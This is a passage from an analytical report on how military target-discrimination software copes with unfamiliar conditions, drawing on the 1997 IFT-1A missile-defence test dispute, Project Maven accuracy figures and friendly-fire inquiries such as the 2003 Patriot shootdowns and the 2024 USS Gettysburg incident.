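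Synthetic examples can also make a model worse. In the simulated radar experiment, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan added 1,000 artificial examples per class. When the generating network was given only the class names, accuracy on known types fell from 84.6% to 78.0%, apparently because it produced echoes that rotors of those types could not make. A generator constrained by rotor physics raised accuracy to 91.1%. The simplest method, adding noise and small shifts to the original examples, did about as well on known types, at 91.0%.

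Broad pretraining has worked best, as it did with the photographs and vehicles. For payloads, Pandat and colleagues adapted PaliGemma, a pretrained model that describes images in words, to drones. It scored 80.4% on the held-out guns, against 42.7% for the conventional detector. Two factors favored PaliGemma in this comparison. Its original pretraining data probably included guns, so only its drone training lacked them. It also often gave a general answer, such as "drone carrying a payload", which the conventional detector could not give. Such an answer, when correct, is still more useful to a crew than a specific but wrong one.

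Pretraining doesn't help if the target covers too few pixels. Lenhard and colleagues cut each image into overlapping tiles and examined each tile at higher resolution. On a long-range dataset, this reduced the miss rate for the smallest drones from 73.5% to 43.4%, but it raised the false discovery rate from 23.5% to 42.6% and the processing time per image from 12 milliseconds to more than 50. A camera with a longer lens would put more pixels on the target without tiling, but it would cover less of the sky.

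## Official tests and field trials

Government tests use real sensors and real targets, so they should be the best evidence of how discrimination software handles the unexpected, but many of the details are secret. The best-documented case is a 1997 US missile-defence test, because allegations of fraud led to several official investigations. It shows how much a good result can depend on knowing the targets in advance, although it involved no drones.

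### IFT-1A: nine objects and a set of predictions

On 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), the US National Missile Defense programme released a mock warhead and several decoys in space and flew an infrared sensor past them. Boeing had built the sensor for a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that steers itself into a warhead above the atmosphere. In this test the sensor rode on a substitute rocket and only recorded signals. Boeing's subcontractor TRW wrote the software to pick out the warhead and ran it on the recordings afterwards.

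GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, counted nine objects, excluding the rocket stage that released them. A later Pentagon investigation counted ten, perhaps by including that stage. In a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8*, Wright and Gronlund (2002) compared the balloons' brightness with the warhead's, using a chart of the signals that TRW's software expected.

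| Object | Number in IFT-1A | Infrared brightness compared with the warhead | In the first three intercept tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Large balloon | 1 | About 6 times | Yes |
| Medium balloon | 2 | About the same | No |
| Small balloon | 2 | A third to a half | No |
| Medium replica of the warhead | 2 | Not given | No |
| Small replica of the warhead | 1 | Not given | No |

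Each object appears as a point of light to a kill vehicle's sensor until a second or two before impact. The software therefore had to rely on each point's brightness in different wavelength bands and how it changed over time, rather than on shape.

TRW ran 1,000 simulations of how the objects would look to the sensor, varying whatever it did not know exactly. From each simulated signal it calculated a few summary numbers, called features. It used the average and spread of each object's features as reference data. After the flight, the software calculated the same features from the real signals, compared them with the reference data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

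A standard measure of fit that uses the same ingredients is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_k^2 = (x-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)$$

where $x$ holds the measured features, $\mu_k$ the average features predicted for object type $k$, and $\Sigma_k$ their predicted spread. With a single feature, $d_k$ is the number of standard deviations between measurement and prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted brightness is 10 ± 1 for a warhead and 16 ± 2 for a balloon. A balloon that only half inflates and shows a brightness of 11 is 1 standard deviation from the warhead prediction and 2.5 from its own, so it fits "warhead" better.

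### Success on a third of the signals

Within 60 days, Boeing and TRW reported that the software had correctly picked out the warhead. They called the test a success and the sensor's performance "excellent". But the sensor had not cooled to its intended temperature, and its power supply had added electrical noise. The false-alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's own requirement. The automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand.

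In April 1998, the two companies disclosed in writing that the claim rested on about a third of the signals, covering 17 of roughly 54 seconds of recording. They had also trimmed the reference data to match. The choice of seconds matters more than this trimming, which is not suspicious in itself. The software compares each signal with the one expected at the same moment of the flight, so anyone who drops signals must also drop the matching predictions.

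Most of the discarded signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was changing and the signals were breaking up. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, found general agreement that these early signals were of little use. Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's basic research office, investigated the allegations for the Pentagon.

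TRW's omission of the final seconds of data is harder to explain. Official reviewers had said that TRW stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that it stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing said the images were blurring as the sensor flew past, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. Godfrey's analysts identified about seven more usable seconds. During that time the software still ranked the warhead first, but the probability it gave to one decoy rose sharply. GAO could not establish whether a decoy would have ranked first if TRW had analysed all the usable data.

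The contractors also updated their predictions after the flight to include the actual cloud cover and sensor temperature history. When they shortened the period of analysis, the predicted features of several objects shifted, some of them substantially. The contractors blamed a faulty module that filled gaps in the signals. Godfrey found this mostly plausible but noted that only rerunning the simulations could confirm it.

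Godfrey considered these practices reasonable because IFT-1A was an experiment, not a verification of the system, and because the contractors had disclosed them. That is a fair standard for judging misconduct, but the result is weak evidence of future performance because the contractors chose the time window and adjusted the predictions after seeing the flight data.

### Well designed but fragile

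Two groups then evaluated TRW's software, and GAO describes both evaluations in a second report from the same day, also called *Missile Defense* (2002). Nichols Research, a contractor that supported the programme office, ran the software on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But Nichols had given it perfect reference data for every attack, and the simulated decoys were simple. Nichols left out the IFT-1A decoys because they were more complex than the threat TRW had to design for. The 45 successes therefore show that the software usually worked when its assumptions were true.

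The second group, the Phase One Engineering Team, consisted of five scientists from government-funded research centres. In January 1999 they reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, but called it "fragile" because it was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched the signals from the real objects. Good reference data required correct information about the targets, the viewing geometry and the timing of the engagement, which the team doubted a defender would always have.

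The team reproduced TRW's ranking, but it used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed and 200 of TRW's own simulations. Nichols had not used the flight data. GAO did not rerun the software, and it concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim.

The team also predicted that the software would succeed in a coming intercept test if every object deployed as expected. That condition had not been met in IFT-1A, where one medium balloon only partly inflated and ended up in the wrong place, and the small replica moved unexpectedly. In an intercept test in July 2000, the large balloon did not inflate properly. Wright and Gronlund quote the programme's director, General Kadish, on the consequence: "the decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected."

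These surprises occurred even though the testers had chosen the objects, the flight path and the time of day, none of which drone defenders control.

### The critics and the official replies

Nira Schwartz joined TRW as a senior engineer in September 1995 and tested a proposed addition to the software, a filter meant to extract more features from the signals. In February 1996 she reported that it did not work and demanded that TRW tell the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under a law that lets individuals bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. She later added claims about the main software and IFT-1A, including a claim that TRW had left out the last seconds because the software chose a decoy during them.

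TRW had removed the filter in October 1996, before the flight, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. Both groups of reviewers later found that the filter could extract extra information, but neither could say whether it would improve discrimination. In 1999 the Justice Department declined to join the lawsuit, relying mainly on the reviewers' reports. The case was dismissed in 2003, partly because the Pentagon withheld classified documents as state secrets, so it did not settle whether Schwartz was right about the software.

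Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the criticism further in a letter to the White House in 2000. In an attachment titled *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, he argued that the signals contained no feature unique to the warhead. The warhead stood out only when it happened to be brightest, which depended on how it and the decoys were turned towards the sensor. An enemy could also change its brightness with a different surface coating. Postol accused the analysts of removing the data on the half-inflated balloon and of choosing favourable time windows, which he compared to rolling dice and throwing away every result except double ones.

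The investigations did not support some of these claims. The FBI found no basis for the charge that anyone had altered data. Godfrey found all the medium balloons in the data that the review team had used. A small, faint decoy was missing from the first analysis, but its features were very different from the warhead's, and the contractors included it in their revised report. Postol had also argued that no signal had a regular oscillation, because the published frequency charts showed no spike. Godfrey found an oscillation in the warhead's signal. A much broader peak hid it on the charts, but Postol could not tell because censors had removed the scales from his copy.

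Godfrey also found that the review team should have discussed the sensor's faults, and called official claims that IFT-1A had demonstrated discrimination "overly broad". An analyst who had worked on the GAO reports later accused GAO of suppressing evidence against the contractor, which GAO denied.

The available evidence does not support the allegation of fraud. Postol's point about coatings and orientation does not depend on that allegation, though, and it fits well with the review team's finding. Software that relies on predicted brightness will be fragile if an object's brightness depends on details that an enemy controls. Postol also made the much stronger claim that the defence could not work at all, which Godfrey's investigation did not examine.

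### Two objects instead of nine

The programme had planned to use all nine objects in its first two intercept tests, in October 1999 and January 2000, but it flew only the mock warhead and the large balloon in those tests and again in the July test. Postol saw this as an attempt to hide the failure of IFT-1A. Officials cited the advice of an expert panel under Larry Welch, which had told them to show that an interceptor could hit a target without decoys before they added any. The programme still kept the balloon as a decoy.

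People inside the programme disagreed about the change. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle flew in these tests in place of Boeing's, wanted to keep all nine objects, and one senior official objected that the system needed fuller testing. Boeing and TRW had recommended four, arguing that each extra object increased the risk that something would look different from the software's predictions.

Tests with simple targets are a sensible way to check steering, and they can support claims about hitting a target. But removing the objects most likely to behave unexpectedly also removes most of the evidence about whether the software can find the target among similar objects. Wright and Gronlund point out that the remaining balloon was easy to tell apart from the warhead because it was six times as bright. The next planned step, in March 2002, added two small balloons that were much dimmer than the warhead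 but still left out the medium balloons, which looked most like it.

### The Air Force recogniser that was 25% right

A much shorter account, from 2021, concerns an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described the test publicly, and Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

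Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but reported 90% confidence. A well-calibrated program with that confidence would make about 10 errors in 100 answers, while his estimate implies about 75. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had little reason to check the answers.

The angle, the number of missiles and the sensor all changed at once, although the article calls the change a subtle tweak. The vehicle experiments suggest that the angle alone could have caused much of the performance loss, but Simpson's account doesn't separate its effect from those of the other two changes. The targets were still surface-to-surface missiles, so this was not a test of a new threat class.

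Simpson's remarks are the only source for the result. He did not give the number of images, the possible answers or the exact score under the original conditions. It is also unclear whether 90% was an average of individual confidence scores or an overall estimate. Retellings have made the test sound more like combat. A 2026 article by Katie Livingstone in Air Force Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment. The case is a credible example of a model giving wrong answers with high confidence after viewing conditions changed, but its numbers are too poorly documented to use as estimates for any other system.

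### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite images. Air Force Times reports that its accuracy is about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the models measured are at least two years old.

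The overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test took place in bad conditions. Suppose accuracy in those conditions was 30%. An overall score of 60% would then imply about 68% accuracy in good conditions if bad conditions made up a fifth of the test, but 90% if they made up half. The article also gives no separate score for human analysts in bad conditions. People see less in snow and fog too, so the figures do not show whether the software loses more accuracy than the analysts do.

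Earlier figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types one week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both figures can be correct if they measure different things. For example, if a model finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 90 other objects as vehicles, it has found 80% of its targets, but 53% of its detections are false.

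*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The drop in the Philippines fits the laboratory finding that a new background can ruin a detector's performance even when the target stays the same. Cameras, flying heights and the people themselves may also have differed, so the background may not explain the whole 40-point drop.

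Newer public evidence is mostly about speed, which can increase without any improvement in labelling accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes the current platform, which combines Maven's detections with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using the platform matched the output of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since then, but gives no updated recognition accuracy.

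Models may have improved greatly since the 2024 figures, but camouflage apparently remains a problem, at least for smaller developers. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the targets are camouflaged. This is a company's estimate without published data, though a seller has little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

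### Counter-drone trials from 2024 to 2026

Testers learn the most about new threats from a counter-drone trial if they fly a drone type that was absent from the model's training data and report the results for that type separately. The jamming of friendly radios during the March 2024 US exercise showed that trials also need to include the harmless signals a working military unit produces.

In September 2025, Shield AI and the defence manufacturer L3Harris said they had demonstrated drone-detection software at a Pentagon technology event, using L3Harris's visible-light and infrared cameras (Shield AI, 2025). The companies claimed that it detected hostile drones faster and at longer range than current systems, even when buildings or clouds partly hid them. Their announcement mentions "multiple classes" of drone but does not name them or say whether the software had been trained on them. It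 also gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of flights.

The companies next planned to fine-tune their models to improve tracking across air, land and sea, by day and night. The demonstration may have covered some of those conditions, but a buyer should not assume that it validated the software for all of them. The account of the demonstration is also a company's own, not a government finding, even though the venue was a government one.

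The Pentagon has set out more specific requirements in its C-UAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement project. It wants aided target recognition (software that finds and identifies targets for a human gunner) to help troops shoot down small drones and tell them from birds. According to Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones*, the software must detect drones at more than 600 metres and support engagement at a minimum of 100 metres, against drones flying at 30 metres per second or more. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers the 500 metres between those distances in about 17 seconds, which leaves a gunner little time to question the software's identification.

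These are requirements, not test results, and they cover only drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). A Shahed is far heavier, so a system could meet them all without being tested on that class of drone. The project has a secondary focus on vehicles and people, which are different target classes and would need their own scores.

The plan also changes the sensor, starting with remotely operated gun turrets on vehicles and later moving to soldiers' small arms. A rifle sight has different optics from a turret and moves with the soldier. The laboratory results on new cameras suggest that software validated on the turret would need retesting on the rifle, even against the same drones.

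Any such trial needs many flights. If a system detects a drone type on all $n$ of its test flights, and the flights are independent, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. Twenty detections in twenty flights support a rate of at least 86%. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% takes 59 flights without a miss. These limits apply only to the drone type and conditions tested, so 59 quadcopter flights provide no such limit for a fixed-wing drone.

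### What secrecy leaves unknown

Security classification slowed almost every attempt to check IFT-1A. The programme office took about four months to give GAO key documents. MIT wanted to investigate two of the reviewers, who worked at its Lincoln Laboratory, but the missile-defence agency refused access to classified material. Godfrey's investigation began three years later. By then, people had retired, memories had faded and one important participant had died.

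Maven is also hard to examine from outside. Kraus notes that it has been exempt from public-records requests for years and that its budget is classified. Much of what the public knows about its early errors comes from Manson's hundreds of interviews, which can reveal failures but cannot replace complete test results.

Armed forces have good reason to keep some test results secret, since a list of the drones that a detector misses would help an enemy choose which ones to send. But this secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a force has tested its software on drone types missing from its training data and classified the results, or has never run the test. Allies who buy the system may not know either, unless the seller shows them which drones were in the training data and which flew in the trial.

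## Investigations of misidentification in combat

Armed forces can keep a test result secret more easily than the loss of an aircraft. When air defenders shoot down a jet from their own side, an official inquiry usually follows, and governments often publish at least a summary. The fullest accounts cover incidents in which crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system in 2003 and a US Navy cruiser in 2024 mistook returning jets for missiles. The published findings mention no learned model, so they are evidence about written rules, data links and people.

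### Patriot in Iraq: nine missiles and two friendly jets

The Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War it has used the system mainly against ballistic missiles, as Hawley recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an Army review of how the system's design suited its operators. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

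Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles. Nine threatened areas it was defending, and the batteries fired at all nine. The board counted eight clear successes, which enough other sensors had observed to confirm, and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The Iraqi missiles were easier to hit because they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. However, their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude, in case they carried chemical warheads, made the task somewhat harder.

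In the same 30 days, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In another incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently because its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. SpaceNews describes what seems to be the same event as a close call in which a battery locked on to a US F-16.

### A jet that met the definition of a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to the Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile flying straight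 at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy's (2013) thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that they were so broad because Patriot units deploy all over the world and have to recognise missiles that fly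 in very different ways.

An example with invented figures shows how such criteria can match a jet. Suppose one anti-radiation missile dives at 30–60° and 700–900 m/s, and another descends at 3–10° and 200–300 m/s. A programmer who wants to catch both might accept any object that flies at 200–900 m/s and descends at 3–60°. A jet descending at 4° and 220 m/s then counts as a missile, because it flies much like the slower weapon. An object diving at 40° and 250 m/s also counts, because separate limits on speed and angle allow combinations that neither missile has.

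If the enemy owns only the faster missile, limits that fit that missile alone would exclude both objects. But the battery would then miss the slower missile if the enemy acquired some without anyone noticing. Counter-drone crews face the same choice. Speed limits wide enough to cover both the piston-engined Shahed and its jet-powered successors would also cover most light aircraft.

The criteria were so wide that a descending friendly jet depended on its IFF reply to avoid being classified as a missile. The inquiry found that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and some power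 failures triggered no cockpit warning.

Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The inquiry judged that this made the accident more likely. But loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.

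The American and British investigations agree on the events but differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder and the classification criteria. The British account is more useful for setting such criteria, because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft without making the criteria better at distinguishing jets from missiles.

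### The second jet, and an unexplained label

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed an F/A-18C Hornet returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each battery had reported a missile to the centre, where operators believed they had to respond quickly.

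If both batteries ran the same software with the same criteria, a single fault could have given both the same wrong answer, even though their two reports may have looked like confirmation. Averaging networks that were trained only on simulated images apparently failed for a similar reason in the vehicle experiments.

Hawley says the F/A-18 was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile, the short-range kind that Patriot was deployed to stop. Broad criteria alone explain this error less convincingly than the Tornado error, because a ballistic missile differs from a jet in speed and height much more than some anti-radiation missiles do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story on the investigation, reports that Central Command's published summary gives no reason for the batteries' mistake. The Defense Science Board says there is often too little data to determine the exact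 causes of such incidents.

### Faults that the Army already knew about

The board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than planners assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It did not single out classification software as the main cause of the shootdowns.

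It criticized Patriot itself because the software, displays and operating procedures seemed poorly matched to the war. The system ran largely automatically, as it would need to under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error could be expected to occur over that many observations, as the earlier calculation of false alarms showed.

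This was a prior shift, because the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles was far higher than in the heavy attacks that suited the automatic mode. The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automated engagement software sometimes misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley also describes a culture of trusting the system without question, a problem that belongs with the research on how crews supervise automation.

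The Army had some measurements of the Patriot's weakness but did not fully act on them, so the case is weaker evidence of unforeseen distribution shift than it first appears. Further tests would have helped only if their results had changed the software, the training or the rules for firing.

### USS Gettysburg: jets taken for cruise missiles

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. Both crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not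 fire at it. Both accounts draw on a 152-page Navy investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025 with many of its conclusions blacked out.

The ship's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. US jets had attacked targets in Yemen that evening, and Houthi forces had responded with missiles and drones sooner than expected. The carrier strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and it had reports of more drones in the air, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

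The drones may have contributed to the error indirectly. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against the incoming drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain and put more friendly aircraft near the threats. The crew of the first jet had been looking for an attack drone and at first thought the cruiser's missile was meant for it.

Several sources of identity information had failed or become unreliable:

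- **Link 16**, the data network that connects the ships and jets, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., a little over two hours before the shots. It had worked poorly for weeks.
- **IFF** had intermittent faults. It sometimes showed out-of-date returns, and sometimes its replies did not match up with tracks from a network that combines the radars of several ships and aircraft.
- **Radar coverage** was reduced on the cruiser until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

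The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Given the missing data, "unknown" was a reasonable label. Many proposals for safer classifiers rely on such a label to prompt a further check. On the Gettysburg, it did not protect the jets. The crew expected cruise missiles and thought no friendly aircraft were left in the air, so they had little reason to read "unknown" as "possibly ours".

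The ship and the carrier had also practised little together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. It had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, and the air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. After the shots began, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after that.

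The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing problems: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues did not step in firmly enough to stop a mistake.

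Software played some part. Navy officers told reporters that Aegis, the system that manages such a ship's sensors and weapons, had faults in how it worked with IFF, and that these affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The fault was in getting identity information to the right track. The published findings do not describe a classifier mistaking a jet for a cruise missile because of its speed or echo, which would be a different problem.

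Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot rule one out. But the documented failures are enough to explain why friendly jets appeared without an identity, and neither jets nor cruise missiles were a new class of object for the cruiser. The case therefore provides little evidence about distribution shift.

### Mistakes involving drones

Drones add a further difficulty because both sides fly them and some types look alike. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. US officials first suggested that the defenders had confused it with an American drone due back at about the same time. According to an early military assessment, however, the base may not have detected the drone because it flew low. If so, the defenders could not have misidentified it, and a better classifier would not have helped.

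In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US Reaper drone over the Red Sea after checks with allies had failed to establish whose it was. Neither missile hit it. Ukrainian forces have also shot down one of their own Switchblades, a small American-made attack drone. The label "drone" would have been correct in both cases, but those firing needed to know whose drone it was. Speed and radar echo are not enough to identify the owner when both sides fly similar drones.

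### Kuwait and Hormuz: established facts and open questions

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew ejected safely. Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire.

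That settles who fired but not why. Some commentators quickly suspected software. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses Patriot's software and finds it unclear why a program would mistake an F-15 for a ballistic missile. But according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, a US official said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles at the jets.

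If so, Patriot did not shoot down the F-15Es, and the main question is what the pilot saw and heard before firing. It was also unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Until investigators publish what the pilot's sensors showed and what ground controllers said, the case is not evidence that a discrimination model failed.

Even less is known about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation was still open, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a wrong label from software, a pilot's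 misjudgement, or a missile that locked on to the wrong object after a correct decision to fire.

The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that a US official told CNN near misses of this kind had been common in the strait, because escorting ships "involves getting close to the drones/missiles in flight". This matters for counter-drone defence because a fighter hunting drones at close range is near its target, and a weapon could hit the wrong one even if a classifier labelled both correctly. The official did not say how many near misses there had been, so their rate cannot be calculated from this remark.

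### Missing denominators and selected failures

All of these events became public because something went wrong. Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how often the same system identified objects correctly in the same conditions. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Hawley counts the two Patriot shootdowns as 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, a rate the Army found unacceptable. Measured against about 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate is roughly one per 20,000. If batteries observed friendly aircraft millions of times, as the board thought possible, the rate is at most about one in a million observations.

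The 18% is the share of Patriot's targets that turned out to be friendly, while the rate per sortie is the average risk per flight. The 18% is also a very uncertain guide to future engagements. If the 11 engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

Less data is available for the Gettysburg. Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times, and TWZ quotes an officer who said that over 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat. By those figures, the shootdown was a rare event in a long campaign, but they do not include how many friendly aircraft the ships tracked or how many of those tracks were briefly mislabeled and then corrected.

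Inquiries also cover some kinds of error more than others. Shooting down a friendly jet leaves wreckage and often surviving crew, and the jet's owner wants an explanation. If a model labels a small drone as a bird, the drone may film a base and leave without anyone learning of the mistake. Public investigations therefore probably over-represent false alarms on crewed aircraft and under-represent missed drones, which may be the error that matters most when a force applies a missile-defence model to counter-UAS work.

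Investigators also cannot use a single case to divide the blame between causes that occurred together. In the Tornado accident, either a working transponder or tighter criteria might have saved the crew, so no percentage of the blame can meaningfully be assigned to the software. The Gettysburg's IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment without leading to a shootdown, so that fault was not enough to cause one by itself. To estimate how much it raised the risk, investigators would have to compare the night of the shootdown with uneventful nights on which the system was also broken.

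Even without an error rate, the Tornado inquiry shows that criteria wide enough for many kinds of missile can also fit a friendly jet. The Tornado case is the clearest classification failure among those below. No learned model has been publicly confirmed to have played a role in any of these cases, so they neither confirm nor contradict the laboratory findings on neural networks. In the table, "not established" means that the public evidence does not settle the question.

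| Case | What the defenders confused | Outside validated conditions? | Learned model involved? | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Friendly jet with an anti-radiation missile | Partly: few missiles among many friendly flights, but earlier tests had shown misclassification | No: programmed criteria | Silent transponder, missing codes, poor communications, training to fire early |
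| Patriot battery, March 2003 | Friendly battery with an enemy missile site | Not established | None reported | A Patriot battery had apparently locked on to the friendly aircraft |
| F/A-18 Hornet, April 2003 | Friendly jet with a ballistic missile | Partly, as for the Tornado | None reported | Two batteries made the same error; the published summary gives no reason |
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Possibly an enemy drone with a returning US drone | Not established | None reported | The drone may have flown too low for detection |
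| Frigate Hessen, February 2024 | US drone with a hostile drone | Not established | None reported | Checks with allies did not identify the owner |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Friendly jets with cruise missiles | Not established: both classes were familiar | None reported | IFF, data-link and radar problems, little joint training, slow cease-fire order |
| Ukrainian Switchblade | Own drone with a hostile drone | Not established | None reported | Not established |
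| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, March 2026 | Friendly jets with a hostile target of unknown type | Not established | Not established | A fighter pilot reportedly fired during a drone attack |
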